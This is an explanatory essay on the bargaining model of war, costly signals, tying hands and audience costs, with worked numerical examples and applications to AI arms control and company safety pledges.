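# Costly signals and credible commitments in crises over advanced technology

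## Why states that would both lose by fighting can still fail to settle

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states that can each resort to force if they fail to settle. Much of it consists of threats and promises, which the state receiving them usually has good reason to doubt. Political scientists have studied two main ways to overcome that doubt. A costly signal is an act that others believe because it involves losses or risks that a state with different aims, or one less willing to fight, would not accept. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others expect a state to carry out. Researchers developed both ideas by studying armies, alliances and nuclear weapons, and now apply them to newer technologies, above all military artificial intelligence (AI) and the most capable "frontier" AI systems.

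Both ideas rest on the bargaining model of war, a theory of why states fight at all. Its standard statement is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, and both sides know beforehand that it will. Whatever division of the spoils a war produces, the two sides could have agreed to it at the start and kept what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from such a deal. It isn't enough to say that each side expected to gain, or that no world government was there to stop them.

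### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner takes the whole prize. War costs each side 0.1, in the same units as the prize.

Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B would rather let A have anything up to 0.7 than fight. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides, and these splits make up the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs A and B the amounts a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

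The bargaining range exists whatever the balance of military power, which determines only where the range lies. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would do better to give up most of the prize than to fight for it. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

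Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize finely. This last assumption looks weakest, because a prize such as the Spanish throne in 1870 seems hard to divide. Fearon answers that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may refuse to honour it, and Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible issues are really problems of commitment.

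### Private information, and why B gambles

States keep secrets about their strength and their resolve, which is how much they are willing to suffer or risk to get their way. Either kind of secret can prevent a settlement.

First, the two states may disagree about their relative strength. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.6, and B thinks its own chance is above 0.6, then A wants at least 0.5 and B wants more than 0.5, so no settlement satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same evidence would arrive at the same odds, so such a disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't.

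Secrets about resolve can cause war even when the two sides agree on the odds of winning. As before, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B's cost of war is 0.1, but now A's cost is either 0.05 or 0.35, and only A knows which. The "tough" type of A accepts no less than 0.55, and the "soft" type accepts anything from 0.25 up. B makes one offer, which A either accepts or rejects by fighting. B believes that A is tough with probability q.

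| B's offer to A | If A is soft | If A is tough | What B expects to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A accepts, B keeps 0.45 | A accepts, B keeps 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | A accepts, B keeps 0.75 | A fights, B gets 0.3 | 0.75 − 0.45q |

Offers in between are pointless because the tough type still refuses them and the soft type would have taken less. The low offer is better for B when 0.75 − 0.45q exceeds 0.45, which happens when q is below two thirds. If B thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects 0.525 from the low offer against a safe 0.45, so it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war. B is acting rationally, knowingly risking war for a better deal.

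B becomes more careful when its own cost of war rises. At a cost of 0.25, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. Fearon's version swaps the roles, so that A makes the demand and B holds the secret, and it allows many types instead of two. In that version, some risk of war always remains if A's costs are low enough.

A cannot solve the problem just by telling B which type it is, because both types want the generous offer and so both have a reason to claim that they are tough. States sometimes have the opposite incentive, and hide their strength or intentions to protect a surprise attack or to avoid looking like the aggressor. In this account, the secret and the incentive to misrepresent it together prevent a settlement.

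Fearon finds both incentives at work in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany already found it hard to back down.

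Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 because they judged their relative strength differently. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even if it attacked at once. Much of this difference came from Japan's better intelligence. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and a better-informed Russia might have been too. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by revealing how it planned to fight.

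Fearon acknowledges a weakness in his argument about hidden military strength. If hidden capabilities often caused wars, the archives should show leaders concluding that a stubborn rival must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve. He suggests that honest disagreement about a complicated military balance may matter more than secrets do.

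### When talk can inform

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the same whether it is true or false. If B believed A's claim to be tough, it would offer 0.55 where it had meant to offer 0.25, and the soft type would gain 0.30 by making the same claim. So B learns nothing from it. Fearon proves the point for his own model: even if the state with the secret can announce anything it likes beforehand, the demand and the risk of war stay the same. (The proof covers cases where the other state doesn't pick its demand at random. He suspected that the result holds more widely but couldn't show it.)

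Talk can still convey information, depending largely on how far the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticise economists for sometimes assuming that talk resolves everything and at other times that nobody should believe any of it. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker whose interests are identical to the listener's can reveal everything, but talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between, where the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. A government might in this way convey that an issue matters "a lot" or "not much", though nobody would trust a finer ranking.

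Talk also helps people who mainly need to coordinate. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding which of them should enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk alone helps them coordinate, but never perfectly while their interests conflict at all. The closest parallel in a crisis is two states that would each attack only if it expected the other to attack. Fearon thinks they should be able to avoid war by talking.

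Evidence from real bargaining also suggests that cheap talk can work. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Posting a round price costs nothing, but buyers can still infer from it that the seller is in a hurry, because a patient seller doesn't want the low offers it attracts. A state that claims to be tough faces no such trade-off, because belief in the claim can only improve the rival's offers.

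A statement that would otherwise be cheap talk can be credible if the speaker has a reputation to protect or can prove what it says. A reputation for honesty may be worth protecting if the same states will meet again over similar disputes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

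### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Even with full information, a settlement can fail because one side will later have reason to break it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot.

Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, 0.5 if B strikes first, and 0.6 if they attack together, and that war costs each side 0.1. A will attack unless a settlement gives it at least 0.65, and B will attack unless it gets at least 0.4, which leaves A at most 0.6. No split meets both conditions, even though both states would prefer a split of 0.6 to 0.4 to the war in which they attack together. Fearon doubts that the problem often takes this pure form. Even in July 1914, he notes,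 leaders did not reason that one side would attack whatever the diplomats arranged. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes the problem of private information harder to manage.

A dispute can be hard to settle when the thing at stake is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state that gives up an important technology, or stops work on one, similarly risks putting its rival in a position to demand more. A declining state may also start a preventive war because its rising rival cannot commit to staying moderate later.

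### Threats, assurances, signals and commitments

A threat is a promise to hurt another state if it does something, or fails to. An assurance is a promise not to hurt it if it complies. Coercion needs both, because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. The Finns could see that Stalin was dangerous, but they had no assurance they could believe.

Signals and commitments are two ways to make such promises believable. A signal helps a rival work out which type of state it faces, while a commitment changes the incentives of the state that makes it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, makes a related distinction between sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, and tying hands, where a leader will suffer politically for backing down.

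The two-type example shows the difference between signaling and commitment. An act would show that A is tough if it reduced the soft type's payoff by more than the 0.30 that type could gain by passing for tough. But the tough type has no reason to perform the act here, because B makes the only offer, and 0.55 is no more than the tough type would get from war. If A could hold out for a share of what peace saves, it would have something to gain from convincing B. Now suppose that A instead arranges, in full view of B, to lose 0.30 if it ever accepts less than 0.55. The soft type, which would previously have accepted 0.25, would now fight rather than accept 0.54, because the penalty would leave it with only 0.24. Both types now reject anything below 0.55, so B offers 0.55 even though it still doesn't know which type it faces.

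Actions in a crisis often both cost money and change a state's chances in a war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, gives the example of mobilisation. She adds that few commitments bind completely, and cites a count in which allies break their word in wartime about 25% of the time.

In brinkmanship, a state raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides and that neither fully controls, then waits for the other to give way. This may work even when nobody would believe a threat to start a war deliberately. It can also show the other side how resolved the state is, because a more resolved state is more willing to risk war. But the danger has to be real, so a state that uses brinkmanship to keep its rival from misjudging its resolve can cause the war it hoped to avert.

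### What changes with advanced technology

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had conceded part of this. States always have secrets and always lack an outside enforcer, so only factors that vary, such as the size of a shift in power, can explain why crises end differently. Technology is one source of that variation. Its effect on bargaining depends on how visible it is, how fast it shifts power, and how closely its military and civilian uses are intertwined.

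States can hold more private information when their capabilities are hard to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. A state might enter a confrontation unaware that a rival's cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

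Fast shifts in power make promises about the future harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and one state quickly gains a decisive lead. Some analysts fear that such a state could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Others think that spies would soon erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. That seems right, since states act on what they expect, but it also means that good evidence that their deterrents would survive could calm them.

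Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that calling a technology "dual use" explains little, because almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two versions look alike, a state needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating, and if the technology is also widespread, those inspections expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

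Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies and found a "dead zone" of technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and which have so many other uses that close inspection would reveal too much. States failed to reach arms control agreements over almost everything in it, including drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could tolerate close inspection. Vaynman and Volpe relied on their own case studies and deliberately set aside politics and the balance of power, so their evidence can't show that technology alone caused the failures. Frontier AI nevertheless looks close to the dead zone, because the same model can serve a bank and an army, and an inspection close enough to tell which would also reveal much else.

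## Costly signals: four ways of paying to be believed

A state that cannot let a rival inspect its laboratories can still show that it is sincere by doing something a less sincere state would find too costly. The theory behind such signals comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) found that employers can learn how productive applicants are from their education, even if education doesn't make them more productive, as long as the more productive applicants need less money, time and effort to get it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would get the same education, and employers would learn nothing from it.

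### The separation condition

In Spence's example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education of level y costs the less productive group y but the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − y* by reaching the required level and 1 by not trying, so these applicants don't try if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 by reaching it, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and each round of hiring confirms what the employer believed.

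The sorting can be wasteful. The employer learns no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the higher requirement costs the productive applicants more. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, the productive applicants end up with only 1.25, so even they would be better off without the signal.

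In a crisis, a costly signal is credible if a state that is telling the truth can bear the cost and a state that is bluffing would not find it worthwhile.

### Sinking costs

Suppose state A wants a rival to give up a disputed territory. The territory is worth 10 to A if A is resolved and 4 if A is unresolved, and only A knows which type it is. War gives A an even chance of winning the territory and causes it losses of 3. Fighting is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the resolved type and 2 − 3 = −1 to the unresolved type, while backing down is worth 0 to both. If the rival refuses to yield, the resolved type will fight and the unresolved type will back down. The rival would yield if it knew that A would fight.

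A can try to convince the rival by sinking a cost, perhaps by holding a large military exercise far from the territory. If the exercise makes the rival yield, the unresolved type gains 4 minus the cost, so it won't hold one that costs more than 4. The resolved type gains 10 minus the cost, which is at least as good as fighting if the cost is at most 8. An exercise that costs more than 4 and at most 8 therefore separates the types, because only the resolved type would hold it.

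Both types pay the same amount for the signal here, unlike Spence's applicants, and it works because they value the territory differently. It would fail if they differed only in how much war would hurt them. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to both types, but the harm from war is 3 for the resolved type and 6 for the unresolved type. Fighting is still worth 2 and −1. The unresolved type would spend up to 10 to make the rival yield, but the resolved type would spend only up to 8 because it could get 2 by fighting, so no sunk cost can separate them. In this setting, a state can show by spending that it cares about an issue, but not that war would hurt it less.

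A signal can make war less likely even if its cost is too low to separate tough challengers from weak ones. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyses a game in which a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 10 if the challenger backs down. Suppose the defender thinks the challenger is equally likely to be tough or weak. If escalating costs nothing, a weak challenger bluffs a quarter of the time and the defender resists half the time, so the chance of war is 25%. If escalating costs a weak challenger 7 and a tough one 5, the weak challenger bluffs as often as before, but the chance of war falls to 7.5%. A successful bluff now gains only 3, so the defender needs to resist just 15% of the time to deter more bluffing. If escalating costs the weak challenger 11, it never bluffs and there is no war.

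### Tying hands

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make credible threats of war to defend its interests around the world. Researchers call the political penalty for backing down, whether from people at home or from other states, an audience cost, and they dispute how often leaders actually face one.

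In the example, the unresolved type values fighting at −1 and backing down at 0. If the rival refuses, a public threat that carries a penalty of more than 1 for backing down will make the unresolved type fight. A sunk cost cannot do this, because the money is lost either way and the unresolved type still does better by backing down.

Fearon compared the two kinds of signal in a pair of games and found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either. The example suggests why. If an unresolved state sank a cost of 3, a resolved state could distinguish itself by sinking slightly more than 4. A rival that expects resolved states to do so will read the smaller signal as weakness and refuse to yield, so the unresolved state will have wasted its 3. When states tie their hands, a resolved state can accept a very large penalty because it doesn't intend to back down, so a rival will doubt a state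 that accepts only a small one. A state that accepts a large penalty isn't bluffing, because it will fight if the rival refuses to yield, whatever its resolve was beforehand.

Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a higher risk of war. To see how both can be true, suppose that A's two types are equally likely, and that there is a 30% chance the rival is too stubborn to yield to anyone. Otherwise, the rival yields if it expects A to fight.

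| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| What A does | Only the resolved type signals, at a cost of 2.8 | Both types accept a penalty just above 1 |
| Resolved type's expected payoff | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Unresolved type's expected payoff | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average payoff | 2.4 | 5.05 |
| Chance of war | 15% | 30% |

The sunk cost has to be 2.8 because the unresolved type would have a 70% chance of gaining 4 by copying the signal. The resolved type bears this cost every time, even when the rival yields. When the types tie their hands instead, neither incurs the penalty for backing down, because both would fight rather than back down. But the unresolved type then ends up in a war it would otherwise have avoided whenever it meets a stubborn rival.

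In the right-hand column, the rival gives way without learning A's type, as with the penalty in the earlier bargaining example. If the rival were more than 80% likely to be stubborn, the unresolved type would no longer take the risk, so tying hands would reveal resolve as well as change incentives.

### Mobilisation does both at once

Fearon admitted that his result on bluffing puzzled him, because the reasoning that rules it out seems plausible but doesn't apply in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, explains this by arguing that mobilising an army, the standard example of a sunk cost, also ties a state's hands, because it improves the state's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. If mobilising raised A's chance of victory from 50% to 80%, for instance, the unresolved type would value fighting at 3.2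 − 3 = 0.2 and would now prefer it to backing down.

In Slantchev's model, the state that holds a territory first decides how much to mobilise. A challenger, which alone knows how much it values the territory, then mobilises or gives up. If it mobilises, the holder can concede or resist, and if the holder resists, the challenger must attack or back down. Each side's chance of victory depends on how much both have mobilised. Fearon had recognised that military spending would affect the outcome of a war, but conjectured that leaders still wouldn't bluff.

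Slantchev's 2004 draft of the paper has two numerical examples. In both, the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder, war costs the holder 0.2, and the challenger's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

In the first example, war would cost the challenger 0.35. The holder doesn't expect such a challenger to do much to take the territory, so it mobilises only 0.07. Challengers who value the territory at 0.33 or more mobilise 0.33, and the holder concedes. About 13% of these challengers are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted. The holder knows this, but the other 87% would fight, and their armies are already mobilised. The holder could have deterred bluffers by mobilising about 0.28 at the start, but that would have cost more than it was worth.

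In the second example, war would cost the challenger only 0.01, and the holder mobilises 0.25. This deters challengers with valuations below 0.36. Those with valuations of 0.55 or more mobilise 0.50, which is enough to make the holder concede. Those in between do better by mobilising a smaller force and fighting, so war breaks out 19% of the time. By then neither side is mistaken about the other, since the holder can work out the challenger's valuation from the size of its army. But both sides have mobilised enough to prefer fighting to conceding, and too little to make the other back down. If the holder had known from the start that the challenger's valuation was 0.5, it would have mobilised about 0.37, and the challenger would have given up.

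So a threat secures peace only if it is credible and also makes war bad enough for the other side. In Slantchev's examples, the mobilisations that achieve this are larger than those that lead to war. The numbers depend on his assumptions, but the basic objection seems hard to avoid, since almost everything an army does in a crisis changes its chances of winning.

### Quek's four mechanisms

Fearon's two signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. The state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterward, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two properties are separate and that two other combinations are possible.

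| | Same whatever the state does later | Depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as building a base abroad | Reducible cost, such as building shelters that make a later war less painful |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost, such as running the base every year | Tied hands, such as a penalty for backing down from a public threat |

Real signals usually combine several of these. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the total cost of building the specialised storage at $384 million, and estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. Upkeep also carries risks, such as accidents and loss of control, which may impress a rival more than the money does.

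A state can sometimes stop paying installments, whereas a sunk cost has already been paid. If dismantling a base, for example, would cost more than keeping it, the rival can treat the future costs as certain. Otherwise the rival has to discount them, and the state may need to tie its hands to make its promise of future payments believable.

A state that incurs a reducible cost recovers some of it by carrying out its threat. Quek describes three ways this can happen. The state may buy weapons that it would have needed in a war anyway, which offsets part of their cost if it fights. It may spend on something that makes war less painful without helping it win, such as civilian shelters. Or a government may lose popularity by raising taxes for defence and regain it if war shows that it was right to do so.

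Quek uses these ideas to explain why states so often signal with acts that look cheap. On 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation would have made a war less costly for the United States, though it did nothing to help it win. Soviet intelligence later reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties, and Khrushchev saw the report shortly before he proposed a peaceful settlement on 26 October. On the same day he learned that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that Washington might be about to invade Cuba, so it's impossible to know how much the hospital report influenced him.

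In the running example, a reducible cost works like a sunk cost and a penalty combined. Suppose A pays 5 and gets it back only if it fights. The unresolved type won't pay, because it would end up with 4 − 5 = −1 even if the rival yielded. The resolved type will pay, because it ends up with 5 if the rival yields, instead of the 2 it expects from war. So the cost separates the types just as a sunk cost of 5 would. But once A has paid, backing down would also forfeit the 5, which is enough to make even the unresolved type fight.

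### Testing the mechanisms

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). Those assigned a reducible cost of 10, for example, read that X had paid 10 and would get it back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

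| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat clearly more believable than a free one, but a low cost did not. Quek connects this with Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal may suggest the sender could not bear a larger cost. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek reports in the abstract that every mechanism works when the cost is high, but the evidence for installments is weak. The threat with a high installment cost differed significantly from the low-cost one (p = 0.040) but not from the free one (p = 0.147).

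The left-hand column gives reason for caution in comparing the mechanisms. All four threats in it carried no cost whatever X did, so they should have been equally believable. Yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, so the wording of the descriptions evidently affected the ratings. Reducible costs produced the steepest rise partly because they started from the lowest rating, and at the highest cost they scored almost exactly the same as tied hands.

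These were also opinions about imaginary countries from people with nothing at stake. Quek had earlier run signaling games with real incentives. Players he had randomly made more resolved were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts and Spence's condition requires. But their opponents failed to infer resolve from the signal, and were just as likely to give in without it as with it.

### Applying the mechanisms to AI

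Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the same four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | CSET's examples |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Unilateral policy statements on AI, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
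| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, commitments to help develop standards, alternative design principles |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits tying hands well, but a state incurs sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. Several of the examples are also hard to classify.

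A policy statement ties a government's hands only if someone would punish the government for ignoring it. A promise to keep humans in control of weapons might meet this condition in a country with a free press and an interested public. But the promise would be cheap talk if nobody outside the defence ministry could tell whether the government had kept it.

Licensing looks more like an installment cost than a sunk one. Companies would bear much of the expense and go on paying as they developed new systems, until a later government repealed the rules. Test facilities are a sunk cost, but they may not satisfy Spence's condition. A state that planned to rush autonomous weapons into service would still want to know whether they worked, so it might gain as much from the facilities as a more cautious state would. And if better testing produces better weapons, Slantchev's objection applies, because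 the spending changes the military balance as well as sending a message.

Verification informs a rival mainly through what it reveals. A rival would learn just as much from a free meter as from an expensive one, provided it could trust the meter's record of how a data centre used its chips. The expense is a signal only if a state that planned to cheat would be less willing to pay it. A rival should also discount meters as an installment, because such a state could agree to them now and remove them later.

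Interpretable models, whose workings people can examine, are a doubtful example of a reducible cost. Quek's definition requires the refund to depend on keeping the promise, but a developer that invests in such models may get its money back through more reliable products even if it breaks its promises about safety. Drones that need a human operator to approve every shot are a closer fit, because a state's spending on operators and secure communications pays off only while it keeps humans in control. But a rival can't see such a design from a distance, and if the restriction is in software, an update could remove it.

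Quek tested threats to fight, whereas many of CSET's proposals are meant to reassure. A state can convince a rival that it cares deeply about AI by spending heavily on it, but this gives the rival little evidence of whether the state will hold back once it is ahead.

CSET notes that some signals are costly by accident. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, it risks falling out with partners who don't share those values and invites accusations of hypocrisy. Companies may also count costs differently from governments. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* adds that a state's ability to send clear, credible signals varies with the technology, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

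### The pledge to pause

CSET also studied how companies signal when they develop and release large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. One of its cases is Anthropic, which delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats this as an installment cost. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, so its future losses were uncertain, but it could not recover any revenue it had already given up. The signal was imperfect because a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited.

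Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards is a harder case. Anthropic dropped the pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

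Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it later dropped, was an attempt to tie hands, because its credibility rested on the penalty for going back on it. Making the pledge cost very little. The company spent money on testing its models and running the policy, but it had other reasons to do so and could have done both without promising to pause. A pause would have been expensive, but the company would bear that expense only if it paused.

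Anthropic did suffer some of that penalty. News organisations reported that it had loosened its safety rules, and employees, customers or officials may trust its next promise less. But Anthropic evidently expected to lose less by dropping the pledge than by keeping it. Because it had written the policy and could amend it openly, it never had to break a rule that was still in force. People usually punish a company less for changing a promise than for secretly breaking one, so a promise that the company can openly amend binds it only weakly.

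Competition weakened it further, because a company loses more by pausing alone as its rivals catch up. A penalty that seemed large enough when the company made its promise can later be too small. In the running example, a penalty just above 1 made the unresolved type fight because fighting was only 1 worse than backing down. If fighting had been 5 worse, the same penalty would not have made that type fight.

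None of this shows that Anthropic was insincere. A company that meant to pause and one that never meant to could both have made the pledge, and both could have dropped it when keeping it meant giving up too much. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't learn much about Anthropic's intentions from the pledge while it stood. The new position may be easier to believe, since a company with a large lead loses less by pausing, but it offers no reassurance about a close race.

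Anthropic could have made the pledge more credible by paying a large deposit to an independent body, to be returned only if the company kept its word for a fixed number of years. The pledge would then have carried a reducible cost. The deposit and any damage to the company's reputation would together have had to exceed what Anthropic stood to lose by pausing while its competitors carried on.

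## Audience costs: whether leaders pay for backing down

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) argued that voters punish leaders who drop public threats, and that democracies can therefore make more believable threats than dictatorships. Political scientists have since found these audience costs far more easily in surveys than in real crises.

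### Fearon's argument

Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit. At every moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down concedes whatever is in dispute, and one who does so in public also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

In the running example, the unresolved type of state A values fighting at −1 and backing down at 0. Suppose its audience cost grows by 0.1 a day, so that after ten days it would rather fight than back down. Suppose the rival also values fighting at −1, but its audience cost grows by only 0.05 a day. On the eleventh day, the rival's audience cost is 0.55, so it still prefers backing down to fighting. It also knows that A will no longer back down, whatever A's type, so it gives way. If both sides had come to prefer fighting to backing down before either learned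 how resolved the other was, they would have gone to war.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. In his model, military strength and the size of the stakes make no direct difference once a crisis has begun, because both sides considered what they knew of them before entering it. Democracies should therefore tend to prevail over autocracies. They should also make fewer half-hearted threats, because their domestic audiences punish leaders more for abandoning one.

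For audience costs to work, leaders have to make threats clear enough for an audience to hold them to. Audiences have to punish leaders for the retreat itself, and rivals have to understand all this well enough to give way.

### Leaders leave themselves a way out

Leaders seldom make threats that clearly commit them to act. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) cites a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a state to something it wasn't already committed to. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences". The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to decide what counted as an answer. Leaders who issued a clear ultimatum almost always intended to fight already, and some wanted an excuse to.

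Leaders have reason to keep threats vague early in a crisis, when they don't know how far the rival will go and make threats partly to find out. A leader who has already promised to fight can't act on what they learn from the threat. Even after a fairly clear threat, a leader can claim that it didn't cover what the rival did, or that a boycott or a bigger defence budget counts as carrying it out. A rival that expects such excuses has less reason to believe the threat.

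Reiter extends the point to almost every method of tying hands. A state that ties its hands gives up the chance to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, and he argues that leaders and societies will rarely do this for a more believable threat. In the running example, when the rival had a 30% chance of being too stubborn to yield, the unresolved type still gained from tying its hands, but only because it valued an unwanted war at −1. If it valued that war at −10, which is still much too mild for a nuclear war, it would expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 and would do better to make no threat.

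Reiter's main evidence comes from the Cold War. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, requires each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked. Reiter also argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy didn't send small forces to Europe as tripwires, meaning troops whose deaths would make it hard for Washington to stay out of a war. He treats Lyndon Johnson as an exception because Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, though he also argues that Johnson knew the treaty offered ways out.

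Reiter expects states to prefer sinking costs, which leaves them free to stay out of a war. Fearon's model favoured tying hands, and the two disagree mainly about how much leaders fear being dragged in.

Reiter thinks that states avoid some methods of tying their hands precisely because those methods would bind them. He doesn't claim that they never do so. When an ally needs more reassurance, leaders sometimes add statements that narrow the loopholes in a treaty, though by as little as they can. This evidence also fits a weaker claim, that states tie their hands loosely. A penalty for backing down that is too small to force a state into war can still make retreat unpleasant, so the difference between a flexible commitment and a binding one is partly a matter of degree.

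### What voters punish

To test whether voters punish leaders for backing down, Tomz (2007) asked Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country attacked another. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that he had threatened to use force and then done nothing. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, even after Tomz took account of their own policy views. They tended to mention his inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

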